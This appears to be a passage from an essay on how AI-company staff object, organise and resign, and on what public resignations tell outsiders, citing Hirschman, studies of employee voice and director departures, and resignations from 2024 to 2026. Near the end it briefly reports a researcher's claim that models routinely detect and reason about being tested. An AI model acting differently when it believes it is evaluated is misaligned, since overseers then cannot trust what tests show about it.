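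Hirschman took up this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, arguing that an official dissenter loses power because everyone can predict his objections and discount them. Leaders let him object on condition that he stays on the team, so he gives up his best weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Simple arithmetic shows why predictable objections carry so little weight. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, ten of them dangerous, and its leaders know the record of each of three reviewers.

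| Reviewer | Objects to dangerous releases | Objects to safe releases | Objections that are right | Dangerous releases she lets pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to almost everything | 9 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 11% | 1 |
| Objects selectively | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% | 1 |
| Saves her influence | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 71% | 5 |

Before anyone speaks, leaders think each release has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. An objection from the first reviewer raises that to only 11 per cent, so leaders have little reason to stop the release. An objection from the second raises it to 50 per cent because she is better at telling dangerous models from safe ones, not because she is braver. She needs good tests to tell them apart.

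The third reviewer has fallen into what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's influence depended on his reputation for effectiveness, which he protected by choosing when to object. He would give way today to be heard on something more important later. Thomson saw senior and famous men do this for years. The reviewer in the table gains credibility this way, but she lets five dangerous releases pass without objecting. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the credibility she gains does not justify her silence.

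The trap also keeps people from resigning. An official who left would lose any chance, however small, of preventing something bad. Thomson thought this problem was worse in America than in countries where a minister who resigns keeps a seat in parliament. AI researchers are better placed because they can move to a rival, a testing organisation or a government institute and keep working on the same problem.

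Thomson allowed that Ball may have done some good, since things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. But Ball could only argue. An AI company can give its critic's objections more force by requiring her approval, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer, or by agreeing before the tests which results would stop a release. Her colleagues may still find her predictable, but listening to her is then not enough to let them go ahead.

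The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at calming critics whose doubts they shared. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on this, including long meetings with Quakers and clergymen. Thomson had to write a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A safety researcher who tells journalists that she shares their fears, and that her company takes them seriously, may be calming critics in the same way, even if everything she says is true. When current Anthropic staff endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, their freedom to do so could have been a sign of a healthy culture or of a company that had grown comfortable with its critics, and the way to tell is to see whether the company's decisions change.

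An earlier loss of staff caused some of the silence in Washington. Senate committees had publicly attacked diplomats who reported frankly from China in the 1940s, and the State Department had lost its best China experts in the purge that followed. Officials in Vietnam remembered this when deciding how candidly to report the enemy's strength, and the ambassador refused to approve some of the candid cables. Leaders in Washington therefore heard less bad news, even from people who were still in their jobs.

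### When employees speak up

Thomson described what he had seen of one government. Researchers have also measured when ordinary employees speak up, mostly in workplaces very unlike an AI company. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 cooks, servers and hosts at a casual restaurant chain. They asked staff how open their general manager was to suggestions, whether they felt safe speaking up, and how often they did so. Detert and Burris then followed 223 shift managers for ten months.

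Staff spoke up more when their manager seemed open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing it. An official open-door policy did not make up for a manager who failed to visibly welcome criticism. In the first study, staff also spoke up more under managers with an inspiring leadership style. In the second, which accounted for how much people had spoken up before, only openness was still linked to speaking up.

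Managers' behaviour had a modest effect, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in speaking up in the first study and 2 per cent in the second. The first study also relied on what staff reported about both their boss and themselves, so contented employees may have given positive answers throughout. Detert and Burris thought the effect might be larger where people can't easily change jobs, whereas an unhappy cook can move to "the store down the street". Sought-after AI researchers can move almost as easily, but a specialist whose skills fit one company's systems may depend much more on her manager.

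The link between openness and speaking up was stronger among shift managers whose bosses rated them as good performers. This fits 80,000 Hours' advice that criticism is taken far more seriously when it comes from someone who is excellent at the job. It also means a company could lose useful warnings from people it considers mediocre, who may see the same faults.

A later study of restaurant managers raises a problem for Hirschman's theory. In his diagram, a loyal member objects hardest just before she leaves. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, studied 499 managers and found that those thinking of leaving had already begun to withdraw and spoke up less. Poor treatment by a boss seemed to silence people partly by making them want to leave. Emotional attachment to the company, the nearest thing in the study to Hirschman's loyalty, did not predict speaking up.

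If safety staff behave in the same way, a company stops getting their warnings some time before they resign, and a manager who watches only resignations will notice too late. They may behave differently, though, because a safety researcher who leaves is still affected by what the company builds, while a manager who leaves a restaurant no longer has to deal with its problems. The study also measured suggestions for improvement, not warnings about disaster. The finding is a better reason to ask quiet staff what they think than to assume that they are all about to resign.

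Detert told CBS News that people decide whether to speak up partly from beliefs they formed under previous employers, which a new boss has to overcome. At a company that has doubled in size within a year, half the staff may still be following unwritten rules from their previous jobs. Detert's work also suggests that formal reporting procedures can reinforce silence if their secrecy makes people think it is dangerous to speak frankly.

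### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Employees who object together are harder to discount than a single official dissenter, and each of them runs less risk. In Gehlbach's account, a letter that many colleagues sign makes organising easier. The most successful such letter at an AI company reversed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI.

Staff demanded the directors' resignation, Altman's return, Greg Brockman's reinstatement and two new lead independent directors, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures at one point on Monday 20 November, and The Irish Times reported that only 23 employees had not signed by the end of that day.

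The signatories included some of the company's top executives and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier. The venture capital firms backing OpenAI stood to lose their whole investment, and Fortune's writer understood that one of them had helped draft the letter. It was therefore not purely a staff initiative, although it would have achieved little if staff had refused to sign.

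Staff risked little by signing because they had jobs waiting at Microsoft. By Monday evening it may have been riskier not to sign, since the 23 who hadn't would have been easy to identify if Altman came back. Some people probably signed out of conviction and others because of their shares or their colleagues, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many signed for each reason.

Altman returned on 22 November, although one director who had voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Staff concerns had also contributed to the dismissal. Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had complained privately about Altman's conduct, including his handling of safety, and the directors acted on their complaints. Within five days, the dismissal was reversed by a public threat from nearly everyone else, who, unlike the two executives, could have closed the company by leaving.

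### "A Right to Warn" and the cost of signing

The letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, had only 13 signatories, none of whom ran a company. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

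The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use contracts or the threat of lost pay to stop criticism about risks. They would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

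Signing this letter was riskier than signing the one in 2023. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Former staff were freer to speak, but some had reason to fear losing their shares. Until that May, OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, as 80,000 Hours describes, and stopped only after a public outcry.

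None of the large AI companies appears to have adopted all four principles. But the request was for protection that would make later objections less dangerous, so its value depends mainly on whether other people can now speak. The anonymous signatures were also informative, because employees who won't put their names to a request for permission to criticise probably don't feel they have that permission.

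### Pacing the Frontier

A far larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

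*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatories on 28 July, which later rose to 1,171 and then to more than 1,300. Olson had earlier counted more than 11,000 people at just four AI companies, so perhaps one in eight of those eligible signed, or fewer, compared with almost everyone at OpenAI in 2023.

Many signatories were very senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was hardly dissenting, because she was publicly agreeing with her chief executive.

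The request was also easy for companies to accept because it was addressed to a government and, as Stan noted, didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it agreed about potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work on it. In an interview that week, Altman said companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's endorsement would probably have been harder to get if staff had asked it to stop a particular training run until it passed an outside test.

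The comments that 76 signatories added in a personal capacity showed more disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models, feared that safety efforts would fail to keep up. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what models can do and was still shocked by the recent pace. These people ran more risk than those who only signed, because they were telling the public that their own industry was acting dangerously. But the risk was probably small, since so many senior colleagues had signed too.

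Signing may have meant more at Google and Meta. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, so staff there lacked the protection of an official endorsement, although some of their leaders had signed.

The letter is still useful despite company approval. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because it would help to create "common knowledge", meaning that people in the industry would know that others shared their concern, and know that the others knew it too. An engineer with the sort of threshold that Granovetter described, who would support a slowdown only if a thousand colleagues did, can now see that they might.

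The letter's practical effect is hard to isolate. When OpenAI disclosed its training slowdown three weeks later, it gave other reasons for it. The letter is unlikely to have caused the announcement, but it may have made the announcement easier to defend.

In October 1969, Daniel Ellsberg and five other analysts at the RAND Corporation took a bigger risk. Their research institute depended heavily on Pentagon contracts, but they wrote to newspapers that the United States should withdraw all its forces from Vietnam within a year. They said they were speaking for themselves and not for RAND, and RAND let them go ahead. Some of their colleagues were furious, fearing that the Pentagon would cut RAND's funding.

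The six had studied the war professionally, and they were asking RAND's main customer to abandon its policy. Their letter was therefore better evidence of serious doubt among experts than a statement the employer endorsed, despite having fewer than a hundredth as many names. But it didn't end the war, and American troops stayed until 1973. Ellsberg evidently didn't think signing a letter was enough, because by the time it appeared he had secretly begun to copy the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about Vietnam, which newspapers published in 1971.

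### Unions and petitions

A union gives staff a permanent organisation, so they don't have to start a new campaign for each letter. OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees in 2026, has no recognised union. About 200 Google DeepMind staff signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025, and that April the Financial Times reported that around 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. DeepMind had about 2,000 employees in Britain.

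In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter backing Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the American military over how the military could use its models. OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon anyway, which prompted Kalinowski to resign. These campaigns were about weapons and surveillance more than extinction, but a campaign about catastrophic risk would need the same methods.

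Unions might also make people more likely to stay. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that union members quit less because they can deal with complaints in another way. Delery, Gupta and colleagues, in *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, tested this at trucking companies. Unionised firms lost fewer workers and gave their staff better ways to speak up. But the link between unions and quitting disappeared once the researchers accounted for pay and benefits, and the opportunity to speak up explained nothing further. If that holds at AI companies, where pay is already very high, a union might do little to stop safety staff from leaving.

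A union could make safety-minded staff harder to ignore. It can pay for legal advice and pass on a complaint without naming the person who made it. Its formal powers over safety would be narrow, however. British law requires an employer that has been ordered to recognise a union to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over the release of a new model. Staff who wanted a say in releases would need the employer to agree to it, and their position would be much stronger if the engineers who train the models had also joined the union.

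## How much a resignation tells outsiders

People outside an AI company can't hear what its safety staff say in meetings, so a public resignation is often the first objection to reach them. Such a resignation is evidence of negligence only if it happens more often at negligent companies than at careful ones. It isn't proof, because even a careful company will occasionally lose someone this way. Employees can misjudge their employer, object to the whole industry or have private reasons for leaving publicly.

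### One resignation and several

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. For a resignation, this is the probability of the resignation if the company neglects safety, divided by the probability of the resignation if it doesn't. If the ratio is 1, outsiders learn nothing from the resignation about whether the company neglects safety.

Suppose each safety-minded employee has a 2 per cent chance of resigning publicly in a given year at a negligent company and a 0.5 per cent chance at a careful one. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. With 20 such staff, the probability of at least one public resignation in a year is 33 per cent at the negligent company (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 9.5 per cent at the careful one (1 − 0.995²⁰), so it is about 3.5 times as likely at the negligent company.

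An outsider who already thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the company was negligent can now raise that to about 60 per cent. The original odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5.

Among 500 safety-minded staff, at least one public resignation is nearly certain at a negligent company and 92 per cent likely at a careful one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.09, so seeing a resignation raises an outsider's suspicion of negligence only to 32 per cent.

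At a large company, the number of resignations matters much more than whether anyone resigned. With 500 safety-minded staff, a negligent company would have about ten resignations a year and a careful company two or three. The table shows how an outsider's initial 30 per cent probability that the company is negligent changes once they know the exact number for the year.

| Public resignations in the year | Suspicion if the company has 20 safety-minded staff | Suspicion if it has 500 |
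|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.4% |
| 5 | over 99% | 19% |
| 6 | over 99% | 49% |
| 7 | over 99% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% |

At the larger company, a single resignation in a whole year is a good sign, because a negligent employer would have had several more.

Real outsiders should be much less confident than the table's figures would suggest. If a careful company's true rate were 1 per cent instead of 0.5, seven resignations among 500 staff would leave the suspicion at 27 per cent, not 80. The calculation also assumes that people decide separately, but two colleagues who resign together after the same meeting provide little more evidence than one would. Since nobody knows the true rates, it is safer to compare a company with its own past or with a rival of similar size.

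Even that comparison can go wrong if outsiders count only the resignations they hear about. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, wrote that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic looked like just another researcher quitting over safety. He thought the news spread because the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made the public anxious, while earlier warnings had gone largely unnoticed outside the field. If journalists now report resignations they would have ignored in 2023, the count will rise even if no company has become more careless.

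### Silent exits and quiet companies

A silent exit is much weaker evidence of negligence than a public resignation. If 18 per cent of staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, and negligence drives out another 2 per cent who say nothing, a silent departure is only about 1.1 times as likely at a negligent company as at a careful one (a likelihood ratio of 20 to 18). Returning to the argument of *Exit, voice and loyalty* in 1974, Hirschman wrote of "the bareness and blankness of silent exit".

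He added that exit may not even reveal that people are unhappy. If dissatisfied customers move among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. AI researchers circulating among three or four companies could hide a shared complaint in the same way. The lopsided flow from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that researchers aren't moving at random, but pay, computing power or safety could each explain it.

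A vague letter is only slightly better. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Mrinank Sharma's letter didn't specify why he was leaving Anthropic, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it in the headline. Readers could tell he was troubled, but someone troubled by the state of the world might write such a letter at either kind of company. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Her reason at least told readers which of the company's promises to watch. A vague writer may be just as sincere, and may have been vague for fear of breaking a contract.

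When nobody resigns publicly, the company may be careful or it may have silenced its staff. In the earlier example of a company with 500 safety-minded employees, a year without a public resignation would have a probability of about 1 in 25,000 if the company were negligent and everyone felt free to speak. At a careful company the probability is 8 per cent. If staff are assumed to feel free to speak, a quiet year therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of care.

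But suppose a negligent company has a one-in-ten chance of having silenced its staff completely, through contracts or fear, and a careful company never would. The probability of a quiet year is then 10 per cent at a negligent company, slightly higher than at a careful one. Because of this modest chance of silencing, a quiet year no longer reassures outsiders but raises their suspicion from 30 to 34 per cent.

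Outsiders therefore need to know whether staff could have spoken. Staff are more likely to have been free to speak if the company has released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, and even more likely if some current employees criticise it under their own names and keep their jobs. A quiet year at such a company is good evidence that staff have few serious safety concerns, but it is hardly any evidence at a company where no one ever says anything critical.

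### What makes a resignation more informative

A sacrifice such as Coxon's forfeited shares shows only that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about their employer. The same sum also matters less to an early employee who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares than to someone in their second year at the company.

Public attention can partly make up for the sacrifice of resigning. Hirschman wrote in 1974 that protest, which economists usually treat as a burden, sometimes becomes rewarding in itself. He had in mind the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University. Someone who finds campaigning more fulfilling than training models gives up less by resigning than the lost pay suggests.

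Specific claims are more useful than general ones because other people can check them. If a researcher says that her company released a named model before finishing a named test, documents or colleagues could prove her wrong, so inventing the claim would be risky. Outsiders also don't need to guess her motives, because those don't affect whether the claim is true. A prediction that the company will behave badly in two years is much harder to use. The most checkable facts are often confidential, so someone who leaves without giving details may still know them.

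How much a resignation tells outsiders also depends on what the person could see. A tester who ran the experiments may know more about one release than a vice-president who read the summary, but the vice-president knows better whether leaders routinely ignore such summaries. Senior people usually have more to lose by leaving, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But they are also more likely to have just lost a struggle over power or resources, which gives them another reason to criticise the winners.

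Confirmation from people who stay is particularly valuable, because they still depend on the company. Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's assertions, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger, also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His agreement is strong evidence of what the staff fear, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic is more negligent than its rivals, since a worried expert at the most careful company might say the same. A denial from current staff would be less informative than a confirmation, because employees have a reason to defend the company whether or not it deserves it.

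The next job can reveal a conflict of interest. Someone who joins a competitor, or founds one and needs to recruit, benefits if customers and engineers lose faith in the old employer. The move may still be sincere, since a researcher who thinks one company is dangerous would naturally prefer to work at another. Leaving AI altogether, as Coxon said he was doing, removes that conflict, but a former insider can have other interests, such as making a living from books, talks or advocacy.

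### Directors who leave before bad news

Nobody has tested whether resignations from AI companies predict safety failures, but researchers have studied a similar question about corporate boards. Independent directors don't work for the company they oversee, but they see much of its private information and can resign when they like.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 2,282 firms between 1999 and 2010, during which 7,154 independent directors left. Most departures had ordinary explanations. Being 70 or older, for example, roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year. The researchers built a statistical model to predict departures from facts such as age, other jobs, attendance at meetings and the firm's past performance. They called a departure a surprise if the model had given the director more than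 a 75 per cent chance of staying another year. About 30 per cent of departures were surprises.

They then looked for four kinds of bad event over the next 12 months: accounts corrected after irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, an acquisition that investors received badly, or an extreme monthly fall in the share price. In a typical year, 18.8 per cent of firms had at least one. A surprise departure raised the probability by about three percentage points, while expected departures made no difference. The pattern was the same for the rarer events. The chance of a fraud lawsuit, normally 3.8 per cent, rose by 0.9 percentage points after a surprise departure.

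An increase from 18.8 to about 22 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. Surprise departures, which usually came without any public complaint, were therefore real but weak evidence of trouble. Departures as a whole did not predict bad events, so outsiders who didn't separate surprises from retirements would have learned nothing.

Losing a good director might also have caused the trouble. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 124 deaths of independent directors, since a death is not a response to a coming lawsuit. Firms did not do detectably worse after these deaths. It is more likely that the directors who chose to leave saw trouble coming and wanted to protect their reputations or avoid extra work. But 124 deaths is a small sample for detecting an effect of three percentage points, so losing a director may also do some harm. The final version, *Do Independent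 Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017), has the same main findings.

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied the less common case of directors who announced their resignations in the press. They found 52 suitable announcements from 1990 to 2003 and compared them with 52 cases in which a director left quietly. In half of the announcements, directors blamed a busy life, citing reasons such as other work, health or family. Dewally and Peck put the other 26 in a "conflict" group, which included both complaints about uncooperative managers and resignations with no stated reason.

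Share prices, adjusted for market movements, fell by an average of 3.1 per cent in the three days around a conflict resignation. After a "busy" resignation, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Firms in the conflict group had weaker boards and falling operating performance, and their accounts showed signs that managers might have inflated earnings. The directors who left these firms were also more likely to have a background in finance and to have sat on the committees that oversee accounts or pay, so they were well placed to know about the problems.

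The study is small, and its result follows partly from how it classified resignations. Dewally and Peck put a resignation in the conflict group if the director linked it to poor performance or if it followed an investigation, so some of these firms were already in visible trouble. The fall in share prices reflects what investors inferred, and they may sometimes have been wrong. Still, investors reacted very differently to the two kinds of announcement, and the accounts suggest they had good reason to.

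In the six months after a conflict resignation, firms' shares beat the market and firms replaced managers more often. Dewally and Peck concluded that public criticism had put pressure on the remaining directors. The managers might have lost their jobs anyway, given how badly some of these firms were doing.

These findings support paying more attention to surprising departures and to leavers who criticise the company, but the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI companies. A director sees the accounts of the whole firm, while a researcher may know one model well and little about the rest. Boards are also small, so one director's departure is more like the example with 20 staff than the one with 500. Accounting scandals are common enough to count, whereas AI companies have had few serious public failures and can keep smaller ones private.

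The method could carry over to AI companies better than the numbers. A researcher with access to staff records could predict departures from length of service, vesting dates and offers from rivals, then check whether the unexpected ones came before safety incidents. For example, leaving just before a large block of shares vests would count as unexpected, while leaving just after would not.

### Officials who resign in protest

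Senior government officials, like AI researchers, sometimes resign over decisions that could harm millions of people. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied resignations from the cabinet and other top posts in the United States and Britain since 1900. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official voiced criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their main figures in *Book Review*.

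| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning officials who protested | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Time's review of *Resignation in Protest*, by Edward Weisband and Thomas M. Franck, compared American officials who resign to guests who leave a bad party but are too polite to say it was bad. Weisband and Franck blamed this silence on a culture of "team play" and, like Thomson, on the lack of a seat in the legislature to fall back on. They proposed requiring cabinet members to come from Congress and keep their seats.

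If resigning in protest really ended careers in Washington, a protest resignation there should be better evidence of a serious objection than one in Britain, because fewer people would do it lightly. In Britain, people who resigned in protest did slightly better afterwards than those who left quietly, so ambition was less of a reason to keep silent.

Shapiro doubted that the figures could support such conclusions. An official might fail to return because the other party won the next election, or because he no longer wanted the job. Shapiro also did not accept that protesters were usually the more principled group. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, and argued that he was too old to have presidential ambitions. Truman said that Ickes "wanted to be President in the worst way". Dean Acheson, by contrast, left the Roosevelt administration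 quietly in 1933 over economic policy. He made sure the president knew how strongly he disagreed, but the public learned almost nothing about the strength of his objection.

Hirschman thought American officials resigned too rarely. In his 1970 book, he argued that the "clamorous exit" of a respected member complements voice (p. 117). When a respected person leaves and says why, those still inside can point to the resignation as proof that their complaint is serious.

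The best-known American example came three years later, in October 1973. President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than carry out the order. According to Shapiro, their departures helped force Nixon to hand over his White House tapes and appoint a new prosecutor, and started the House impeachment investigation.

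The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox and stayed. He later told a congressional subcommittee that another resignation would have crippled the Justice Department, and that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both advised him to remain. Shapiro credits him with keeping the prosecutors' office running and appointing a capable successor to Cox. The resignations alerted the public, but someone inside also had to keep the investigation going.

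An AI researcher's resignation would rarely be as clear as Richardson's. He had promised the Senate that he wouldn't dismiss Cox without good cause, so everyone could see which order he was refusing and why. Outsiders usually can't see what a safety researcher refused to do. The closest case would be a head of safety who resigned instead of approving a particular release, when the company's published rules required her approval. How much the person resigning is respected also depends on the audience. A researcher most of the public has never heard of may be well known to every engineer in the field, and those engineers can judge the complaint better.

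### Resignation letters as cover letters

The journalist Jacob Silverman has criticised AI researchers' resignation letters for serving as cover letters. A researcher who writes that he quit because his work was too powerful for his conscience is also telling future employers that he did important work and has a conscience. If the letter is mainly meant to impress employers, the public shouldn't treat it as a warning.

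One reply is that sought-after researchers don't need such letters. They can already choose among several companies, and an executive may hesitate to hire someone who publicly criticised their last employer. Going by Weisband and Franck's figures, protesting was a poor way for American officials to seek another job. But AI researchers may be more like the British ministers. Anthropic, for example, hired Jan Leike after he criticised OpenAI. Nobody has compared the later careers of AI researchers who protested with those who left quietly, so it isn't clear whether protest usually helps or hurts.

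Even if Silverman is right about many of the letters, they are still some evidence. Suppose that at any company, careful or negligent, an extra 1 per cent of safety-minded staff resign publicly each year to improve their prospects. The rates in the earlier example rise from 2 and 0.5 per cent to 3 and 1.5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for each resignation falls from 4 to 2. Self-promotion weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless, unless people who resign for attention greatly outnumber the others who resign.

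Research on company directors offers a better reply, because those directors were also acting in their own interest. Dewally and Peck found that directors who resigned publicly were mostly in their mid-fifties, with years of work ahead, while those who left quietly were around 65 and often retiring. They concluded that the public leavers wanted to protect their reputations. Yet the directors who left over conflict were leaving firms with real problems. Someone who expects a scandal has a selfish reason to leave publicly, which makes the departure informative.

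A safety researcher who expects an AI company to cause a disaster may resign to avoid being the person who signed off on it. The criticism that a resignation letter is a cover letter for the next job is strongest when the leaver gives up little money, makes no claim that anyone can check and soon has a better job at a rival. It is much weaker when the leaver names a test the company didn't run, because outsiders can ask the company about it.

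## What public resignations have changed, 2024 to 2026

Even when a resignation convinces outsiders that an AI company is taking too much risk, nothing changes unless the company changes its conduct or legislators change the law. The main public resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 received very different amounts of attention. Some preceded changes inside the companies, but those changes usually had several other possible causes, and no resignation has clearly led to a law.

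### Leike and Brundage, 2024

Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Sam Altman replied publicly, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Eleven days after Jan Leike publicly explained his resignation, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee. Sam Altman sat on it at first, but in September the company made it an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. The committee has since formally requested two delays, so its creation is probably the most useful change to follow any of these resignations. Leike's resignation can't have been the only cause. Ilya Sutskever left in the same week, OpenAI's exit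 contracts had caused a scandal, and the company was starting to train its next major model.

Leike had also complained that his team struggled to get computing power. After a group of senators asked about this, Altman said in August that at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power would go to safety work across the company. OpenAI had made its original promise to Leike's team, which no longer existed, and under the new promise, OpenAI could decide what counted as safety work. No law followed Leike's resignation. California's legislature was already considering an AI safety bill when he resigned, and the governor vetoed it that September.

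Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 on friendlier terms. His warning that no frontier company was ready drew little lasting attention, and Lichtenberg leaves it out of a list of notable warnings since 2023.

Brundage may have had more effect since then. His institute campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside them. But many others had called for the same thing, and both companies acted only after the Hugging Face attack.

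### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He came closest to criticizing the company in a passage quoted by CNN, where he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The reply made him look less important and didn't address his remark about values, but he had given the company nothing specific to answer. His post had about a million views after two days.

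In the first half of 2026, Anthropic weakened its own safety pledge and called for the whole industry to slow down, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Sharma hadn't asked for any particular change, so it is hard to see either step as a response to him.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, announced her resignation the same week in a New York Times essay. She made a much more specific complaint, that advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. She wrote that people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN, and there is no public sign that the essay changed the company's advertising plans.

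Other departures also drew attention that week. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within 24 hours of each other. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". People following the news would have seen complaints about advertising, pornography and corporate values, but no shared demand that a company or legislator could accept or refuse.

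### Coxon's warning

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had been at Anthropic for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would do it responsibly. He also accused executives of toning down for the press the fears they expressed in private. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Coxon's suggested remedy, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and his objection to private companies making such decisions alone.

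When Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was accusing Anthropic of taking part in a dangerous race. Readers could easily have concluded that the company had already cut corners, but he told Axios that he hadn't seen this happen and only feared it, because a company under pressure to race has to "skip steps in the oversight process".

Coxon told Axios he also left because models were becoming harder to monitor. He said they now routinely detect when researchers are testing them and reason about being tested. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

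He gave up his Anthropic shares but still owns shares in OpenAI. Those would probably lose value if governments halted AI development, but they might gain value if customers left only Anthropic. He criticised both companies, so the shares give him no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The resignation drew far more attention than any earlier one. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By paddo's count, the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. However, one person can view a post several times and may not believe it. Polls from before and after the resignation would better show whether it changed public opinion, but no pollster seems to have published a comparison.

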